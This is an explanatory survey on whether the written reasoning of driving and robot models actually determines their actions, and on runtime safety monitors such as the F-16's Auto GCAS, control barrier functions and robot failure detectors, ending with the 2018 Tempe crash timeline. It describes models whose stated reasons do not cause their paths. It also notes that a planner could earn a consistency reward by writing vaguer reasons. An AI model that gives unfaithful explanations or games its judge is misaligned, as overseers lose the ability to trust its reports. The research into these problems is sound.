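Even if a model's stated reason doesn't affect the car's path, it might correctly name the object that does. Manalu and colleagues tested this by erasing the object the model had named, along with its shadow and reflections, from every camera frame in which it appeared, and running the model again. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

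The new reasoning stopped mentioning the erased object, so the models were not just naming objects that usually appear in such scenes. But the new path did not always match the new reasoning. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. After the researchers erased the truck, the model wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

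The truck was apparently not necessary for that path, although the model had given it as the reason. The researchers don't report how often this happened, so the example shows that such mismatches occur but not that they are common.

The test also left part of the truck's influence in place, because the researchers erased the truck from the images but kept the record of the car's recent motion. If the car had already begun to move right because of the truck, the model could continue that movement after the truck was erased. To remove the truck's influence completely, they would also have to replace the motion record with one from a car that had never encountered the truck.

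### Questions about causes

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models understand what affects a car's movement. It sorts the objects in each scene by their influence. At a junction, for example, a green light may be the reason the car can proceed. A pedestrian standing by the crossing has no effect yet but would if they stepped out, and a parked car at the side may be irrelevant.

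The researchers wrote 7,285 questions about 850 recorded scenes, mostly with yes-or-no answers. A typical question is what currently allows the car to turn left. A language model drafted the analysis of each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the drafts. A later check of 365 questions found three wrong answers.

Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest of the 13 models, with 70.6% of its answers correct, where guessing would have given 45.8%. The best driving model scored 69.3%, but Alpamayo-1.5 scored only 36.9%. A score below chance suggests a bias towards one answer or trouble with the format, because the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model understands less than one that guesses.

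Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan more accurate paths. The correlation between the share of correct answers and path error was −0.1. With only 13 models, the true value could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Comparing models also can't show whether any one of them uses its reasoning to plan.

In another test, the researchers described a change to the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing, and asked each model whether it would have to react and what path it would take. Alpamayo-1.5's path changed appropriately in 16.8% of cases and stayed essentially the same in 34%. ORION's path stayed the same in 98.7%. Some of Alpamayo-1.5's paths changed appropriately even though its verbal answer was wrong.

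Chembu and colleagues also tried something close to the overwrite test on four models, using one scene in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with five alternatives, which called for faster acceleration, a left turn, a right turn, an emergency stop at a red light, and caution because of a pedestrian. With the camera images available, none had a noticeable effect on any model.

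For Alpamayo-1.5, this conflicts with Manalu's finding that false decisions moved its path by about half a metre or more on average. Manalu's evidence is stronger because it comes from hundreds of scenes in the format the model was built for, while the other result comes from a single scene in a different dataset. Both could be true if the text affects the path in some scenes but not others.

### When the text adds little

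The most likely explanation for these results is that the camera images and the car's recent motion already determine most of the path. A car can't change its speed or direction much in a few seconds. At a steady 50 km/h, it travels about 42 metres in three seconds, and braking at a moderate 2 m/s² reduces that by only 9 metres. A model that continued the current motion would therefore be right about most of the distance, and the images could supply much of the rest.

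When the model drives, it writes its reasoning from the same images and motion record that it uses to compute the path. Writing may help it organise this information, but the text can't add new facts about the scene.

Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write their training text. They gave it the path that the human driver went on to take and told it to phrase the decision as a prediction, so the text could reveal the driver's next move to the model during training. The trained model still barely used its reasoning, presumably because the text about motion and route already gave it enough information to produce a good path.

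Chembu and colleagues' masking test supports this explanation for one model, OpenREAD. When the model had the camera images, its path did not follow the false reasoning. The path began to follow the reasoning when the researchers hid the images, and followed it more closely when they also hid the car's recent motion. The text apparently could steer the car, but the other inputs normally outweighed it.

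Redundant inputs can't fully explain why a model's path departs from its stated reason, however. In the same scene, Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't follow the false reasoning even with the images and motion record hidden, when the text was the only guide to what to do. A model's design and training must matter too, and developers have tried to train models whose driving follows their reasons more closely.

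The explanation also fits the robot arm that used its text most when the image didn't show which task to do. A car's recent motion is similarly uninformative when it is standing still at a crossing. Over the next three seconds, the car travels 0 metres if it waits and 9 metres if it accelerates at 2 m/s². Researchers could take a scene in which the images leave the choice open, and write "wait for the pedestrian" in one run and "the pedestrian has waved us on" in another. An average over hundreds of ordinary scenes could easily hide a large effect in a few moments like this, when a passenger would also most want to know the reason.

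## Training driving models to give reasons that match their driving

Ordinary training does little to make a driving model use the text it writes when choosing a path. Developers usually train the model to imitate annotated recordings, then improve it with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model produces several outputs for each scene, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the path, the path can improve while the text stays the same.

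Foutter and colleagues compared an Alpamayo model's output before and after reinforcement learning. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two explanations differed and whether each fitted the scene. After training, the model's paths were often closer to the human driver's even when the explanation was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the explanation had improved too, so the quality of the paths and the quality of the explanations were not entirely separate.

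These results don't prove that the model ignored its explanations, because reinforcement learning may have improved how the model turns "slow down" into a smooth path, so that the same explanation led to better driving. But developers can't assume that improving a model's driving also improves its explanations.

### Rewarding consistency

Foutter and colleagues then trained their own planner with a reward for consistent text. The planner writes a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre, followed by 24 positions covering the next six seconds. A second model, Pinocchio, estimates whether each of five links in this chain holds. The table gives an invented example of a failure for each link, and the share of outputs in which the link held after each kind of training.

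| Link | Example of a failure | Trained on path error alone | Trained with Pinocchio as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene to description | The description mentions a cyclist who isn't there | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Description to justification | The car must wait for a bus, but the description says the road is empty | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Justification to manoeuvre | The car must wait for the bus, so it will overtake | 95.5% | 97.3% |
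| Manoeuvre to path | The manoeuvre is "stop", but the path continues at full speed | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification to path | The car will slow down gently, but the path brakes hard | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five | | 43.4% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio learned from 40,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some contained deliberate contradictions, such as a justification taken from a different scene. Four people also labelled 100 examples, and Gemini's labels matched the majority's in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

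Apart from a term for correct formatting, the planner's reward was

reward = −(path error in metres) + log P₁ + log P₂ + log P₃ + log P₄ + log P₅

where each P is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that a link holds. The logarithms make a single broken link expensive. If all five probabilities are 0.95, they add up to −0.26. If one drops to 0.05, the total is −3.20, which costs the planner as much as 2.9 metres of extra path error.

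The percentages in the table come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany, whereas the training scenes came from the United States. The gain in consistency is worth the small rise in average path error, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

A simpler method achieved much of the same gain. When a general-purpose model scored the planner's output against reference reasoning, 57.5% of outputs were fully consistent. *WorkDrive* (2026), which deals with roadworks, describes an even simpler reward that compares the stated manoeuvre with the average curvature of the path. This reward needs no second model to judge the match, but curvature alone can't distinguish turning from following a bend, and the justification isn't checked.

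Gemini also scored the final outputs, so Foutter and colleagues' planner may partly have learned what Gemini accepts. Gemini was instructed to count a justification as consistent with the path if it made no specific claim about the movement, so a planner could raise its score by writing vaguer reasons.

The researchers also tested the planner on 66 scenes to which Gemini had added a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the text and the path were each a sensible response to the hazard, and whether they matched each other. The planner met all of these criteria in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5.

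That is five successful scenes against about three. If the two models were equally good, eight successes would split five to three or more unevenly about 70% of the time. The version trained on path error alone also succeeded in three scenes.

Gemini accepted the planner's text in 12 of the 66 scenes and its path in 21. If the two were unrelated, we would expect both to be acceptable in about four scenes (12 × 21 / 66 = 3.8), close to the five that met the joint criterion. The comparison is rough because the joint criterion is not exactly the same as this overlap, but it gives little sign that identifying a hazard in its text made the planner react to it.

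### Consistent text that does nothing

Foutter and colleagues give a proof sketch that consistency is necessary for faithfulness. Under their strict definition, a planner is faithful only if each step in its chain depends only on the one before it. Everything relevant in the justification must then come from the description, everything relevant in the manoeuvre from the justification, and so on. A perfect judge would find every link in such a chain consistent, so a planner that fails any of the five checks under that judge is not faithful by this definition.

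The argument also depends on each step making sense given the one before. A badly trained planner could accelerate when its only input is the word "stop". The text would then cause the path but be inconsistent with it. This is a minor problem, because few people would accept "stop" as a reason for accelerating.

The first link is harder to justify as a requirement for faithfulness, because a wrong description of the scene can still be the true cause of a decision. Pinocchio should mark the first link as broken in such cases, so its overall score combines faithfulness with accuracy about the scene. Even after training with Pinocchio, the first link failed more often than any other.

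Consistency is not sufficient for faithfulness, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A car could brake whenever the brake lights of the van ahead come on, while a separate part of its software generates text about traffic lights. At a red light, the van brakes and the software generates text saying that the light is red, that the car must therefore wait, and that the manoeuvre is "stop". The car stops. All five links hold, but if an engineer changed the text to "the light is green, proceed", the car would still stop behind the van.

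Rewarding a driving model for consistency between its text and its path doesn't ensure that the text affects the path. The model can earn the reward by making its path follow its text, or by getting better at writing text that predicts its path. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the text while keeping the model's other inputs the same, as in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

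Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the overwrite test. It favoured planners that were more confident in their path after reading their own text than after reading text for a different manoeuvre. Only 43.9% of the resulting outputs were fully consistent, about the same as with training on path error alone. They measured consistency and path error but not how far replacing the text moved the path, so this reward may have made the text more influential without making it more consistent.

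### Reasons copied from a transparent planner

In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the reasons in their training text from the internal records of rule-based planners. These programs follow explicit rules, such as comparing the distance to a red light with the distance the car needs to stop. The researchers ran three planners in simulation, chose the one that drove best in each type of scene, and converted its record into text. They then trained a network to write this text and output the car's path from camera images and the car's recent motion.

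With three cameras, the average path error over three seconds was 0.47 metres without reasoning text, 0.28 metres with short reasoning text, and 0.26 metres with detailed reasoning text.

One training example suggests why the text helps so much. Its text puts a red light 11.6 metres away, then gives the distance at half-second intervals as 9.4, 7.3 and 5.4 metres. Subtracting these from 11.6 gives 2.2, 4.3 and 6.2 metres, which are close to the first three positions on the path, at 2.17, 4.27 and 6.18 metres ahead of the car. A network that has written this text can get most of the path by subtraction, which it could not do from "slow down for the red light".

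Gao and colleagues argue that the reasoning is tied to the movement by construction. This is true of the planner, because the recorded calculations produced its path, but it may not be true of the network, which learns only that certain images go with certain text and paths. The network may use the distances in its text, or it may predict the path directly from the images and the car's recent motion. In the red-light example, the car had already slowed from 6.1 to 4.3 metres per second over the previous two seconds, so the network could have predicted further braking without the text.

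A planner's true reason for an action can depend on things that the network learning from it can't detect. The same text includes a count of 37 objects around the car, but a network with three forward-facing cameras probably can't detect all of them, so it can only learn to write a likely number. If the planner brakes for something outside the network's view, the network learns to give a reason that it had no way of detecting.

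Gao and colleagues measured how closely the network's paths matched the planner's, but didn't test whether changing the text changed the path. Their results show that the text is functional, at least during training. There is some reason to hope that the text is also faithful, because using the written distances would be an easy way to get the path right, but the results don't establish this.

### Annotators who know what happened next

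Most training text comes from an annotator model, not from a record of the decision. The model is given a recording of a human driver, often along with the path the driver went on to take, and writes a reason. Foutter and colleagues, for example, gave Gemini pictures of the future path and a chart of the car's speed, and told it not to mention either in its justification.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, tested whether seeing the driver's future path leads an annotator to justify a known outcome. They chose 100 scenes in which the car braked hard, stopped or turned sharply. Qwen3.5-397B explained each scene twice from the same images and instructions, once with ten positions from the future path and once without. Two people rated the explanations without knowing which version they were reading.

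| | Future path hidden | Future path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Severe hallucinations | 29% | 50% |
| Preferred in direct comparisons | 60.5% | 24% |

The remaining 15.5% of comparisons were ties. A severe hallucination was an invented detail important enough to affect the decision. In one case, the annotator model was given a path that turned, and its explanation cited a mandatory-turn sign that didn't exist.

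This is good evidence that showing the path harms the explanations, because nothing else differed between the versions. The percentages probably don't apply to ordinary driving, since the researchers chose difficult scenes. The raters judged how well each explanation fitted the scene, not whether it reported what produced the decision.

When the path is hidden, the annotator gives reasons for its own decision, which may differ from the human driver's, so its text doesn't reveal why the driver braked. If developers then pair that text with the driver's path, they may train a model to write one thing and do another. To avoid this, they would need to leave out scenes where the text and the path don't match.

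Huang and colleagues propose a different procedure. The model commits to a decision, then sees six possible paths and picks the one that best fits. Without extra training, this raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 28.1% to 56.6%, where guessing would give 16.7%. Training with this procedure raised it to 77.9%. However, the model still has the images when it picks a path, so it could ignore its stated decision and choose based on the scene.

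### Making the path depend on the words

In the usual design, the planner, which produces the movement, can use the images as well as the text. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) restricts what the language part of a driving model can pass to the planner. The language part decides whether the car should stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and adds a target such as a stopping distance. The system converts the decision, the target and the current speed into a code for the planner. The code contains none of the language part's internal values, so it can't carry unstated reasons.

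The planner still has its own information about the scene, so it could ignore the code. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues trained it on several decisions for the same scene. If the human driver slowed down, for example, their software also generated versions in which the car stopped or kept its speed along the same route, and excluded any that caused a collision or broke a traffic rule. Only the decision distinguished these examples, so the planner had to use it to get them right. *RoboThink* used the same idea by replacing the feedback to a robot arm during training.

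In simulated driving, the planner's path contradicted the stated decision in 1.8% of frames. This is stronger evidence that the decision influences the path than a high consistency score alone, because the training required different paths for different decisions in the same scene. But the constraint is learned, so the path isn't guaranteed to match the decision in an unfamiliar scene. The decisions also cover only speed, not steering.

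More importantly, the code doesn't include a reason. If the model writes "slow to 5 metres per second because a pedestrian is waiting", the planner receives only the decision to slow down and the target speed. The decision may therefore explain the path faithfully even if the pedestrian had nothing to do with the decision.

A stricter design would let the planner see only the text, so the planner would have to be a separate network from the one that processes the images. *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) describes a robot model that comes close, by passing its reasoning to the movement stage through a single vector computed at the end of the written text. But the network has also processed the images by then, so the vector can carry information that the text doesn't mention.

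That network would need text like Gao and colleagues' red-light example, with a distance for every half second. Their detailed answers were about nine times as long as the path alone, and the car would have to wait for the model to write them. The text would also be out of date if a pedestrian stepped out while the car was following it.

### Costs and tests

The table compares the main cost of each approach with a test that could show whether it worked.

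| Approach | Main cost | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward consistency | Slightly less accurate paths, and a judge that may reward vague text | Replace the justification and manoeuvre, and see whether the path changes to match |
| Copy a planner's reasons | Long text, and training limited to simulations that the planner can handle | Increase the written distances to the red light by two metres, and see whether the car stops two metres later |
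| Pass only a stated decision | A fixed list of decisions, and training paths for each one | Give every safe decision in the same unfamiliar scene, and see whether the planner carries it out |
| Pass only text | Delay, and the loss of any detail the text leaves out | Change one detail, and see whether only the corresponding part of the path changes |

All four tests need scenes in which more than one path is safe, because otherwise the car may be right to ignore the new text. They should also use changes that the model wasn't trained on. Tang and colleagues found that language models trained to report some of their internal values didn't learn to report others. A planner might similarly learn to follow a few standard commands without using the rest of its text.

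A stated reason for a decision needs a separate test. If the reason given for slowing down is a pedestrian, for example, one test is to remove the pedestrian's influence from both the images and the record of recent motion, then check whether the model still decides to slow down.

Making the text control the path also makes errors in the text more dangerous. If the text fails to mention a truck, a planner that follows the text may drive on, whereas one that ignores it might still brake. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by ruling out decisions that are unsafe or illegal according to the model's own perception, such as accelerating towards a red light. But this check won't rule out accelerating if the model doesn't detect the red light.

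## Automatic ground collision avoidance: a safety monitor that needs no reasons

A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks an agent while it runs and can override or stop it. One with its own sensors might still stop a car whose driving model has missed a red light. Some F-16 fighter aircraft have carried a runtime monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It overrides human pilots without needing any explanation from them.

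Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Automatic voice warnings sounded in the cockpit, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover, but he was unconscious and couldn't respond. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its earlier rate of descent, it would have fallen that far in little more than three seconds.

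### From prediction to recovery

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain's height, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In flight, the system uses GPS and inertial navigation to work out where the aircraft is on the map.

It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The recovery is always a roll until the aircraft is upright, then a pull at about five times the force of gravity. The system continuously compares the predicted path with a profile of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. While the path clears the profile, the recovery can wait, so the system leaves the pilot in control. As the aircraft gets closer to the ground, arrows converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot flies the recovery.

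The autopilot stops pulling up and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. The pilot can also end the recovery at any time, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works*. A pilot who is awake can pull harder than the autopilot does. The first pilot the system saved did this and recovered 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot would have alone.

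The system applies the same rule regardless of why the aircraft is diving. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped to develop the system, lists several common causes, including unconsciousness, disorientation, distraction and fixation on a target. The rule would also work if the pilot's own account were false. For example, a disoriented pilot may sincerely believe that the aircraft is level.

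A short, faithful explanation of the monitor's action is that the predicted recovery path touched the terrain profile. Engineers could test this by lowering the terrain in the map and repeating the flight in a simulator, where the recovery should then start later. This explanation is easy to find because people wrote the monitor's rule, but it doesn't cover why the aircraft was diving.

### Aircraft saved and false alarms avoided

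Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, perhaps because its count is older. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (December 2026) reported that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s. That month, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said it had saved at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The US Navy also plans to install the system on two types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

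The counts come from organisations that developed the system, and counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. There is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but more when the pilot was awake and helped with the recovery. AFRL says that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

The U.S. Air Force reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights before it entered service. If the tests resembled real emergencies, that record is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560 (95% confidence).

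Fighter pilots often need to fly low, so a monitor that took over whenever they did would interfere with their flying, even if it might prevent more crashes. Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering.

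To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they classed an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An aircraft diving at 30° and 400 knots drops about 150 metres in that time, so the system has to act within those 150 metres to avoid both a nuisance recovery and a crash.

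The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. For low-level flying, pilots can choose a setting with smaller buffers and less protection.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it is in use. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler backup can bring the machine to a safe state. A monitor checks for danger, and a switch determines which controller's commands reach the motors. Engineers need to verify the backup, the monitor and the switch, but not the complex controller, which could be a person or a neural network.

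The monitor must check whether the backup could still prevent a collision, not just whether the machine is safe at the moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time.

A basic version of the check has three steps:

1. Predict the state the machine will be in after the complex controller's next command.
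2. Simulate the backup from that state until the machine reaches a state where it can safely remain, such as standing still.
3. If the simulated machine stays safe throughout, allow the command. Otherwise, use the backup.

If the backup can save the machine at the start, it will remain able to, because the check allows only commands that lead to another state from which the backup works. This holds whatever commands the complex controller issues, as long as the simulation is accurate.

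The backup doesn't have to be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) develops a variant in which an unverified backup proposes escape routes and the monitor checks each one. If the backup fails to find a new safe route, the machine follows the last one that passed.

Switching can be abrupt, however. A car that intervened only by braking as hard as possible would be unpleasant to ride in, and might repeatedly start and stop braking as it moved in and out of danger. Auto GCAS avoids this repeated switching by continuing the recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

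### Braking in time

A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a formula, h, that is zero or positive whenever the machine can still avoid the hazard. Take a wheeled robot moving towards an obstacle d metres away at speed v, with maximum braking b. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), so

h = d − v²/(2b)

At 2 m/s with braking of 4 m/s², the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from the obstacle, h is 1 metre.

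The filter limits how fast this margin can shrink. The usual condition is that h must not fall faster than kh, where k is a number the designer chooses. If u is the robot's acceleration, then d shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance changes at rate vu/b, which gives

−v − vu/b ≥ −kh, or u ≤ b(kh/v − 1)

The table applies this limit to the robot at 2 m/s, with k = 2 per second.

| Distance to the obstacle | Margin h | What the filter allows |
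|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m | Acceleration of up to 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | Constant speed or braking |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | Braking of at least 2 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | Full braking, 4 m/s² |

The filter passes on the policy's command unchanged if it is within the limit, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that meets the limit. This slows the robot gradually, whereas a filter that could only switch to full braking would let it continue at 2 m/s until the last half metre.

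A robot moving at 2 m/s travels another 0.2 metres for every 0.1 seconds that braking is delayed. The next table shows how the stopping distance would change if the robot had to write a reason before braking. Two of the delays are the extra times that robot-arm models needed for text in the experiments by Lu and colleagues and in *DualCoT-VLA*.

| Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
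| None | 0.5 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.7 m |
| 0.35 s (text in the model of Lu and colleagues) | 1.2 m |
| 1 s | 2.5 m |
| 3.1 s (text in *DualCoT-VLA*) | 6.7 m |

Suppose a person steps out one metre ahead of a moving robot. If the robot brakes at once, it stops with half a metre to spare, but if it first takes a second to write a reason, it hits the person at full speed after half a second.

The robot could also drive slowly enough to have time to write before braking. To stop within 0.5 metres after a one-second delay, its speed must satisfy v + v²/8 = 0.5, which gives 0.47 m/s, less than a quarter of its original speed. It would be better for the robot to brake first and write afterwards.

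Barrier functions also work on much faster machines. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested them on a modified F-16, with limits on altitude, on the forces of turning and on where the aircraft could go. Their filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, finds how close it would come to breaking a limit, and blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

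When the aircraft is well inside its limits, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. λ rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits even when the human pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is good evidence that the filter doesn't depend on the pilot's cooperation, although the flights didn't test it with an AI pilot.

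### Filters around learned robot policies

Researchers have begun to put similar filters between vision-language-action models and the robots they control. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two earlier examples that leave the policy unchanged. One prevents collisions by keeping the robot clear of nearby shapes. The other adds limits that depend on what the objects are, which could stop a robot from carrying a cup of water over a laptop.

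These policies produce commands in chunks, and *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) argues that checking each command separately doesn't suit them well. Its filter adjusts the entire chunk, changing it as little as possible while keeping a minimum distance from the obstacle. With this filter, a real robot arm went around a bottle and finished its task. But the filter runs only when the policy produces a new chunk. If a chunk lasts half a second, a person's hand moving at 1 m/s can travel half a metre before the next check.

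Keeping the gripper away from the bottle doesn't stop the robot's elbow from hitting it either. Two papers from September 2026, *VLPSA* and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, address this by extending such filters to more of the robot's body.

Some hazards are hard to express as a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) deals with a robot that has to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. Filters for such tasks learn from camera images to predict the results of the robot's actions. One filter prevented spills but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag, which Auto GCAS's developers would have called a nuisance.

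The paper attributes part of the problem to how filters learn what counts as a failure. If a classifier labels every situation as either "spilled" or "not spilled", the filter can't distinguish a slightly riskier tilt from a safer one until a spill is imminent. It then has to intervene suddenly, as in the switch to full braking. A measure that changes smoothly as the danger grows, like distance in the braking example, would allow smaller corrections.

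### Alarms from inside the policy

A filter needs a definition of the hazard, but a robot can fail in ways nobody has defined. Failure detectors instead look for signs of trouble in the policy itself. According to *VLA-Scope* (2026), the detector in *SAFE* (2025) is a small neural network that takes a policy's internal features as input and was trained on earlier attempts to distinguish features associated with success from those associated with failure.

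*VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure. It measures how far the activity in the policy's last layer is from its usual pattern in the training data, and checks whether successive chunks of commands match. For example, the robot model π0 can compute 50 commands but carry out only the first five before computing another 50. The two chunks then overlap by 45 commands, and a large difference between them in the overlap suggests that the policy's choice of action is uncertain.

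Designers have to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set this threshold from successful runs. In a simple version, engineers record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, if it resembles the runs used to set the threshold. Runs on an unfamiliar task may not resemble them, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher. *FailureSpot* also lets the threshold vary during a run, because scores rise and fall even when nothing is wrong.

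Even a false-alarm rate of 5% may be too high. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and fails 20 times. A detector that catches 90% of failures would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones (5% of the 980 successes), so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Pilots would turn such a system off. A warehouse might tolerate it if each alarm only made the arm pause for a second, but not if a person had to come and look.

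Detectors are much worse at identifying what has gone wrong than at detecting that something has. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also required a detector to classify the failure at its first alarm. One version did better than guessing in simulation, even on unfamiliar tasks, but no better than guessing on unfamiliar tasks with a real robot.

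| | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 39.3% | 25.9% | 14.3% |
| Real robot | 57.2% | 15.8% | 20.0% |

An operator should therefore judge the alarm separately from its stated cause. The alarm may be a good reason to stop the robot even if that cause, such as "dropped object", is wrong. The predictor in *VLA-Scope* adds up weighted evidence, so engineers can calculate how much of a warning came from the robot's movements and how much from the policy's internal features. This calculation faithfully explains the warning, but it doesn't explain why the robot is failing.

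### What a monitor can't check

Auto GCAS only prevents collisions with the ground. AFRL attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions, which require a different system. Similarly, a robot's collision filter would keep a pan from hitting a child but might not protect the child from the pan's heat unless someone had designed it to. Adding monitors to cover more dangers can create conflicts. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and enter a forbidden area. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the system may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary in doing so.

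A monitor also depends on its sensors and its model of the machine. If Auto GCAS received a false reading of which way was up, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore disables itself when a system it relies on fails, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

The braking robot has the same weakness. On a wet floor, it might be able to brake at only 2 m/s². A filter that simply switches to full braking, and is still set for 4 m/s², would let the robot travel at 2 m/s until it was half a metre from the obstacle. The robot would then hit the obstacle at 1.4 m/s. A barrier function with the wrong value of b would also overestimate the margin.

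A monitor that shares the policy's perception may fail at the same moment as the policy. *Your Model Already Knows* proposes a filter guided by the policy's attention. This is convenient, but if the policy fails to detect a glass door, the filter may miss it too. Separate sensors cost more but make such shared failures less likely.

A more basic limit is that these monitors don't check whether the goal is right. Auto GCAS will let a pilot fly safely to the wrong airfield. A collision filter will let a robot put bleach in the drinks cupboard, and may help it do so by steering the bottle around the glasses. Engineers could add a rule against storing bleach with drinks, but they can't list every wrong goal in advance, because whether a goal is wrong often depends on what the user asked for.

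Stated plans are useful here because a person who reads "put the bleach in the drinks cupboard" can stop the robot before it moves. Software can also compare the plan with the user's request, and can check the robot's actions against the plan, as Wu and colleagues did. The plan protects the user only if it determines what the robot does, so it has to pass the overwrite test. It doesn't need to describe the braking or the grip, because the monitor limits both without using the plan.

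Monitors sometimes need the goal as an input too. Auto GCAS has to stay inactive during landing because landing is an intentional approach to the ground. A table-wiping robot has to touch tables, so a filter that kept it away from every object would make it useless. Its written plan could specify which surface the filter should let it touch. But the plan shouldn't be able to relax the limits that protect people, because a mistake in the plan could then disable the monitor just as the robot was about to act on that mistake.

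## Robotaxi collisions: finding causes from recorded data

When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators have to work out why. A pedestrian's death in 2018 shows how much they can learn from recorded data alone, because the car's software did not explain its decisions in words.

### Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked Uber for a playback of the sensor data and the car's movements, and used it to build a timeline of the crash.

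| Time before impact | Speed | Classified as | Predicted path | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None | Nothing |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary | Nothing |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary | Nothing |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | Nothing |
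| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary | Nothing |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Into the car's way | Began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Into the car's way | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

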